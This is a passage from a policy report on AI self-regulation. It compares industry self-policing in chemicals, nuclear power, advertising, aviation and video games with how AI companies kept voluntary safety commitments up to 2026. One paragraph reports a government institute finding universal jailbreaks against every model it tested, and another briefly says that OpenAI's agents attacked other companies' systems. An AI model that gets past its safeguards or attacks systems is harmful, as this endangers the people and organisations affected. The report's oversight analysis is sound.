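In November 2026 Newsom's government published recommendations that took this division further. The state, "not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", and independent testers should check models throughout training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office. The proposal still depends on companies giving the testers access to their models, but the companies would no longer decide what counts as a pass.

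### Information capture

More information from companies doesn't always help a regulator. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases where participants gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting large amounts of complex material.

A well-meant legal duty lets companies overwhelm an agency with information. An American agency that proposes a rule must invite public comments and consider them, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important one. Companies have no incentive to be brief. A company can send hundreds of pages of technical objections, all of which may be true, and an official has to read each one and perhaps answer it. The agency slows down, or softens the rule to avoid a lawsuit. Groups with two or three staff can't keep up with the details and drop out, so the officials end up discussing the rule mostly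 with the industry.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Washington looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten federal agencies. After removing mass-campaign letters, attachments shorter than two pages and some other material, they had 2,664 substantial comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When checked against documents that people had marked by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format. The researchers then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

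Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, but they cited less evidence than any other type of organisation. Comments of equal length from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which cited far more websites than research. Trade associations, which often speak for industry, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies.

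Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, although the researchers had also expected this, as industry does so in public health. Thirty-eight commenters, only ten of them businesses, made 55% of all the self-citations. But when businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little sign that public comments alone were a route to information capture. That is good evidence against the simple idea that industry experts overwhelm officials with citations. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's mechanism, which depends partly on volume. The comparison adjusts for length, so it leaves out one of the main ways to swamp an agency. A company that sends 40 pages still gives officials ten times as much to read as a charity that sends four. Claims without citations can also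 be harder to check. When a company writes that its engineers find a test unworkable, an official may have no source to look up.

Companies also have other channels, including private meetings, testimony to Congress and the press. In a 2011 study of American rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner and two colleagues found that even before the agency published its proposals, industry had far more contact with officials than public interest groups did. There is no comparable count of contacts between AI companies and federal agencies. AI companies often call for "evidence-based" policy, but Tran and colleagues suggest that this may be a delaying tactic, since businesses' comments contain so little evidence when an agency asks for it.

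### Who writes Europe's technical standards

The EU gave industry a more formal role. The AI Act says in general terms what a high-risk system, such as software for sorting job applicants, must achieve. For example, it must be accurate enough, and its makers must manage its risks. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company doesn't have to follow them, but if it does, the authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements the standards cover, so in practice a standard is very close to law.

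The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce these standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing them. Its members join through national standards bodies. Many are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours organisations that can spare an expert for several years of meetings. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four people each.

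A head count doesn't show who won the arguments, and an engineer from a company may propose a strict test. Companies also disagree with each other. A firm that sells AI to hospitals might want a demanding standard that reassures its customers, while the firm that supplies the underlying model might prefer to leave the work to others. But civil society groups objected mainly because of the kind of decision the committee had to make. A standard on bias has to settle how large a difference in treatment between men and women is acceptable, which is a question of fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2023 that standards committees lacked the expertise for such questions, and that groups that had it often lacked the time and money to attend.

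The work was also late. The Commission had wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, but they were still unfinished that October, when CEN and CENELEC let small groups of experts complete the most delayed drafts and let the committee skip a final vote. These measures saved time by giving other participants fewer chances to object. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Most of these duties had been due to apply in August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has since moved them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

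There is little evidence that industry members dragged out the work on purpose. The subject was new, the committee worked by consensus, and many companies complained that they couldn't prepare without the standards. But the arrangement was seriously flawed, because legislators had made the law's timetable depend in practice on a private committee that faced no penalty for being late and drew more than half its members from the industry and its advisers. If the Commission had written its own basic standards to apply when the deadline passed, anyone who wanted a delay would have gained less from it.

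For frontier models, a separate voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving companies discretion could weaken the limits on agents under both arrangements. They also think overseeing agents properly will take technical skill and money that governments currently struggle to provide.

### Building public expertise

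Britain has gone furthest in trying to bring AI expertise into government. In 2023 it put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Some of its leaders came from the companies, including Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had worked at OpenAI. A government that pays well enough can therefore hire some of the expertise that only the companies are thought to have, though people who come from the industry may also share its assumptions.

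The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and tries to defeat their safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. In a report that December, it said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These are methods that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. They were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time the institute's experts needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

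A single developer would struggle to produce this knowledge. OpenAI can attack its own safeguards, but it doesn't normally get to attack Anthropic's before release and compare the two. A public body also has no product to sell, and it can publish results that embarrass a company. So the claim that only developers can understand these systems is too strong. A competent outsider with access can learn a great deal, and may notice things the developers missed.

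The institute's difficulty is getting access, because no British law obliges a company to give it a model before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not done so, months after agreeing in principle, at Britain's AI safety summit, to government testing. Cooperation improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies still decide which version to share, how early to share it, and whether to include internal models that they don't plan to sell.

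The institute could do some of its work without permission. Anyone can test a released model through the ordinary service, or download one whose developer has published it. But a commercial model will refuse many dangerous requests, so a test that finds nothing dangerous may show only that the refusals worked. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past them, the institute needs a version with the safeguards turned off. Only the company can supply that, and it can decline to supply the next one if it dislikes the results.

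## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airliners also need inspectors who understand them nearly as well as the people who run them. Governments have often let the industries supply those inspectors and sometimes write the rules. In a few cases, researchers have measured the results.

### Chemicals

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's response to Bhopal, is the scheme that researchers have measured most closely. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they required procedures and did not limit how much companies could pollute. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it chose the amount, and it could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the trade association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no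 iron fist". The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes, but it never did so during the 1990s.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution without formal penalties. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and between 130 and 160 of those firms were members of the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported.

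Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it.

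A later study with more years of data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. After correcting for the kind of firm that chose to join, it found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership set plants back by about four years.

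Yet the same two economists found that the programme prevented accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), their main estimate was 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The programme may have worked on accidents because companies already had their own reasons to prevent them. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions usually do neither.

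From 2005 the association required outside certification, which critics had long demanded. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents.

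The certification criteria may explain this. According to an earlier draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), a company had to have a management system and demonstrate progress, but the standard set no level of emissions, so a dirty plant with good paperwork could pass. The programme also had less to add over time, because by 2002 the law covered 75% of its original activities, compared with 13% in 1988. The audits that AI companies promised in September 2026 could disappoint in the same way if the auditors only confirm that each company has internal controls.

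### Nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. INPO seems at least as close to its industry as Responsible Care, since its board consists mostly of utility chief executives. But the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry in 2011, described much tougher inspections.

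Every two years, a team of about 20 people studied each nuclear site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site. About a third were permanent INPO staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry. INPO matched industry salaries, so it didn't lose its experts to the companies they inspected. After the inspection, the site received a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, and any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

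The utilities also insured their plants through a mutual company they owned together, which charged less for sites with the best grades. A utility that left INPO risked losing this insurance.

Much of INPO's reputation comes from the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't fix them. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut. When the company proposed a plan for restarting it, an INPO panel condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the INPO history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), described the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At Peach Bottom, more than two years of pressure from other utilities achieved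 little until the NRC ordered the shutdown.

The commission credited INPO with helping to improve safety, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the NRC was supervising the same plants throughout. Neither body caught every problem. In 2002, after years of inspections by both, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel.

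Public oversight of nuclear power may shrink just as companies outside INPO enter the industry. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. By April 2026, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC was planning to reduce inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture. But several new reactor companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, had not joined INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

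### Online advertising

In the late 1990s advertising networks began tracking people from one website to another to build profiles of their interests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, at first hoped that internet companies would protect privacy voluntarily. But its survey in 2000 found that only 20% of a random sample of websites even partly followed four basic privacy practices: notice, choice, access and security. By May of that year the FTC had given up on voluntary protection and asked Congress for a law (FTC, 2000).

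Two months later a group of networks, calling itself the Network Advertising Initiative, published its own code. The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling* that the group was trying to avoid new federal rules. The FTC unanimously praised the code but still wanted legislation. Jodie Bernstein, head of its consumer protection bureau, explained in E-Commerce Times' *FTC Backs Away from Net Privacy Regulation* that the group's members made up more than 90% of the market, and that a law would cover the rest and guarantee compliance.

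Congress passed no such law. In 2001 the FTC got a new chair, Timothy Muris, who dropped the request and promised to enforce existing law more vigorously. Within a few years the Initiative had shrunk to a handful of members. The industry seems to have forestalled a law by regulating itself, then neglected self-regulation once the threat had gone, although a change of administration and the attacks of 11 September 2001 also made privacy a lower priority for Congress.

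The code itself was weak. It let people opt out of targeted advertisements, but the networks recorded that choice in a cookie, so anyone who cleared their cookies was opted back in. In 2011, after the Initiative had been revived, Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, tested 64 of its members and found that about half left tracking cookies in place after a user opted out. Most of them weren't breaking the code, which required them to stop showing targeted advertisements but restricted data collection much less.

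By the end of 2010, the FTC's staff had concluded that the industry's efforts had been too slow and had not protected people adequately. In 2012, the commission again asked Congress for a general privacy law, twelve years after its first request.

The FTC did find one use for the code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Initiative's code. The FTC could demand such a penalty only because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case, so a company without such an order would have risked much less.

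### Aircraft

Aviation differs from the other cases because the government writes the rules and no airliner can carry passengers without its approval. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers. This form of co-regulation seemed to work very well for decades. The oil spill commission praised it in 2011 as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. The commission noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold.

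The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with the agency's staff. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of authorised representatives whom it selected and managed itself.

That unit handled much of the approval of the 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. After test flights in 2016, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. The company did not properly revise the safety assessment it had given the FAA, and it persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

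The authorised representatives had the expertise to act for the FAA, but Boeing controlled their careers. Investigators for the transportation committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some representatives had known about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software. Boeing itself considered a delay that long potentially catastrophic, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

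The FAA had the legal power to stop the plane but didn't use it because it didn't know what had changed. At the end of 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually and manufacturers to disclose more about systems that could take control from a pilot. An outside test of an AI model could fail in the same way if the company later changes the model and decides for itself that the change is minor.

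### Video games

In 1993 two senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to legislate if the industry didn't start rating its games. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board the following year. Publishers describe a game's content to the board and submit footage, and the board assigns an age rating. It can fine publishers that hide content. Most large shops won't stock unrated games.

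To test whether shops enforced the ratings, the FTC sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to buy games meant for people aged 17 or over. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded, compared with 42% in 2006 and 13% in 2010. Music shops did much worse, still selling albums with explicit-content warnings to 47% of the children in 2012.

The threat of legislation can't explain all of this. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, because it violated the right to free speech. After that, no state could credibly threaten to pass one. When the FTC repeated its test in 2012, the figure was still 13%. A year is a short time, but shops evidently didn't abandon their checks as soon as the threat had passed. Checking a customer's age costs shops very little, and they don't want a reputation for selling violent games to 13-year-olds.

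### What the successes had in common

| Industry | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | What a rule-breaker risked | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Trade association | The companies, then hired certifiers | Expulsion, in theory | Probably fewer accidents, but no sign of lower pollution |
| Nuclear power | INPO, alongside the NRC | INPO's staff and engineers from other utilities, plus the NRC | Dearer insurance, lost jobs, closure by the NRC | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
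| Online advertising | The advertising networks | Mostly the networks | Little, unless it deceived consumers | Tracking continued |
| Aircraft | The FAA | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Loss of approval to fly | Decades of progress, then two crashes |
| Video games | Rating board | The board, and the FTC's young shoppers | Fines, no shelf space | Sales to children fell from 85% of attempts to 13% |

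King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who understand the business and don't depend on the firm they are judging. The later cases fit this conclusion well. INPO's inspectors understood reactors, worked for other employers, and could call on a regulator. Boeing's representatives were informed but weren't outsiders. The chemical industry used outside certifiers, but their job didn't include judging how much a plant polluted. For video games, even a 13-year-old could serve as the outsider, because anyone can tell whether a shop sold the game.

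The outsiders also need a threat they can use, though not necessarily a new law. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories that had promised to audit themselves for breaches of the Clean Air Act. Factories were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were inspecting them and their competitors heavily, but less likely to if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were the least likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

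So routine inspection may be better than a threat at getting a company to keep a promise, even if the threat is good at getting the company to make it. The advertising networks faced a threat but were not routinely inspected. If the same pattern holds for AI, the pressure that produced the accord of September 2026 is weak evidence of whether the companies will carry it out.

Regulators have sometimes withdrawn because a voluntary scheme existed. The oil spill commission gave two examples. After American power companies opposed regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste, and offered a voluntary plan, the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the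 programme during the financial crisis four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

INPO's founders believed that another serious accident at any nuclear plant could end the whole industry, so each utility had a strong interest in the safety of the others' plants. AI companies are in a similar position politically. After OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems in 2026, legislators proposed rules for every frontier developer, including those whose agents had attacked no one. Nash, in a study of trade association codes, observed that these codes tend to appear in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe, and AI is now such an industry.

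The comparison is weaker commercially. When INPO began, most utilities had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. But a customer who stops trusting OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day, so an AI company can gain from a rival's accident unless it is serious enough to bring legal restrictions on the whole industry. AI companies also have more reason than utilities did to keep a useful safety method to themselves if it reveals something about how they train their models.

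Self-regulation should be easier with so few frontier companies. Six signed the September accord, whereas INPO was inspecting 26 utilities around 2010, and six chief executives could easily meet to hear each other's grades. But no regulator has the power to close an unsafe developer, and the companies have no mutual insurer to make carelessness expensive. They might also hesitate to punish one another, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may do to each other. King and Lenox gave antitrust law as one reason the chemical association was so lenient. And a developer outside the group, perhaps in another country, could cause the accident that all six are trying to avoid.

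AI also has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, to which the law required every large plant to report its emissions in the same units, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. King and Lenox needed that data to show that Responsible Care wasn't working, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. For AI, someone would first have to decide what to measure, then require companies to report it whether or not they had signed a voluntary commitment.

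## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

AI has no such register, so anyone checking the companies' promises has to rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this material in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* to check whether companies had kept the commitments that the Biden White House began collecting in July 2023.

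### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the same eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, followed by eight more companies that September and Apple the following July. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They would reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-made sound and pictures, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they committed to research on risks to society and to using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

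The White House set out the commitments in three pages, with some very loose wording. The July version covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so on one reading a company had no obligations for a new model that was the second best in the world. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

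Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One indicator was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

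The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues elsewhere give the average as 22.9%, but the company scores they describe average 17%.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company left its weights unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and they have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Still, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three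 points available for weight security, so companies didn't have to stay completely silent.

Companies scored an average of 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. These low scores are harder to excuse. Such rewards work only if people know about them, so a company that disclosed no reward scheme probably didn't have one.

High scores need to be read with the same care. The highest, 92%, was for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, but half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, and most of those got full marks automatically. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations,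 even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Even a company that kept all its commitments might have behaved the same way without signing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. They had no scores from before the signing and didn't score companies that never signed, so they couldn't measure what the promises changed, which King and Lenox were able to do for chemical plants.

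The philosopher Paul de Laat had found a similarly wide spread among companies that adopted ethical principles before ChatGPT. For *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), he searched the web for signs that 24 AI companies had put their principles into practice. About three of the largest had taken valuable steps, particularly by developing software tools and giving them away, and de Laat thought the charge of ethics washing didn't apply to them.

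More precise wording would have made the 2023 commitments easier to judge, but outsiders can't always check even a precise promise. In the same month as the White House announcement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Only people inside OpenAI could see whether the company was keeping that promise. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

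### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed up at the Seoul summit in May 2024 each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether they had done so. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in their framework.

The deadline had an effect. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI published a draft. These companies are very unlikely to have published at the same time by coincidence, so this is some of the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what AI companies did. But the change was in what they published, and outsiders could see much less of how they used the frameworks afterwards.

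Some companies missed the deadline for publishing their frameworks. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen, but in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed only twelve companies with published frameworks. The list did not include France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung or China's Zhipu. xAI had published a draft, but it applied only to future models that the company wasn't yet developing. xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months, but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and published one the following month.

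Google and OpenAI had safety frameworks in place on time, but sometimes published safety information about particular models late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google had called the first release experimental, which is a weak excuse, since members of the public were already using the model and could have misused it. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI may well have been right, since it had already released more capable models. But a company that decides for itself which models count can reduce what it has to do without breaking its promise.

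The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that in 2023 called for a pause on large AI models, grades the companies on a much wider range of safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies got grades in the D range. A panel of experts judged the companies against what the panel thought they should do. The grades are therefore a poor measure of whether a company did what it had promised, since it could fully keep a modest promise and still get a D.

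### Changing the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Frontier safety frameworks are supposed to change, because the science is new and a rule that seemed sensible in 2023 may turn out to be useless. But some changes have made it easier for companies to continue developing AI.

In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind had noted in its framework that one company's security measures do much less good if the others don't match them. In May, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer covered theft by employees who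 already had access to the systems handling the model's weights.

Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026. Its original framework, from September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic envisaged relaxing this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. The new version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on its models' risks. It would still delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

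Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping the company's model training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also thought that no single company could implement some of the strictest safeguards in its old policy, and that governments had not made the rules it hoped for.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing the risks weren't keeping up with the models. Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November, the day before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

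Kaplan's reasoning is plausible. If one careful company stops and four others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful people a few months later. But everybody knew in 2023 that Anthropic had competitors. The promise to pause was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. The company's explanation therefore supports the critics' main claim that competition will eventually lead companies to abandon any promise they can withdraw on their own. Anthropic may still have meant the promise in 2023 and misjudged how long it would want to keep it.

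California's SB 53 was already in force by then, but it didn't prevent the change. It requires a large developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer can still remove a promise. The law may give companies a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their own rules but not for having weak ones.

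That same month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

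### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration had its own voluntary arrangements before the accord, but their terms were secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises. An executive order of 2 June 2026 relied on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government still hadn't published three months later. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the text and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to the models.

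Trump made the accord of 29 September public by posting it on his social network, Truth Social. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this accord.

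*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the four layers of control the companies agreed to. A company might want to stop a model from reaching the internet while engineers test its hacking skills.

- **Internal controls.** The engineers restrict the model's access and monitor what it does.
- **An internal team.** Other employees check that the restriction works and that somebody fixes any holes.
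- **An outside auditor.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

A safety system needs several of these layers because each can catch the previous one's mistakes.

The accord has no legal force, and Mascellino noted that it created no new regulatory requirements. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made clear the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said on the same day that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

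The companies had no deadlines at first, but in early December they agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. According to Stan's list, by 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

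No deadline had passed when the companies agreed to these dates, so there was no compliance to judge yet. Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. Each company also writes its own standards, so a careless company could still pass its audit.

Some signatories can also meet the first deadlines without changing much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have had teams working on model safety for years, and two weeks before the accord Amodei had already promised to admit embedded evaluators. If these companies report in January that they have a safety team and an outside assessor, the reports will be true, but little of this will be due to the accord. The accord may require more of xAI, which did not sign the 2023 commitments and was late with its Seoul framework.

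Avani Desai, the head of a cybersecurity assessment firm, raised another problem in November by asking who would audit the AI auditors (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The question is still fair, because financial auditors need a licence, which they can lose, while an AI company can hire any auditor it considers independent.

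Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify them. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in the first two respects because it has dates and a short list of signatories, most of which build frontier models. It does little for public verification, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

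### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

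The Paris signatories' promise of outside testing is weaker than the one in the White House accord, because a company can decide that testing isn't appropriate. But they also promised to tell people outside the company about accidents, which the accord's four layers don't include.

| Commitment | Companies that signed | Easiest part to check from outside | Hardest part to check |
|---|---|---|---|
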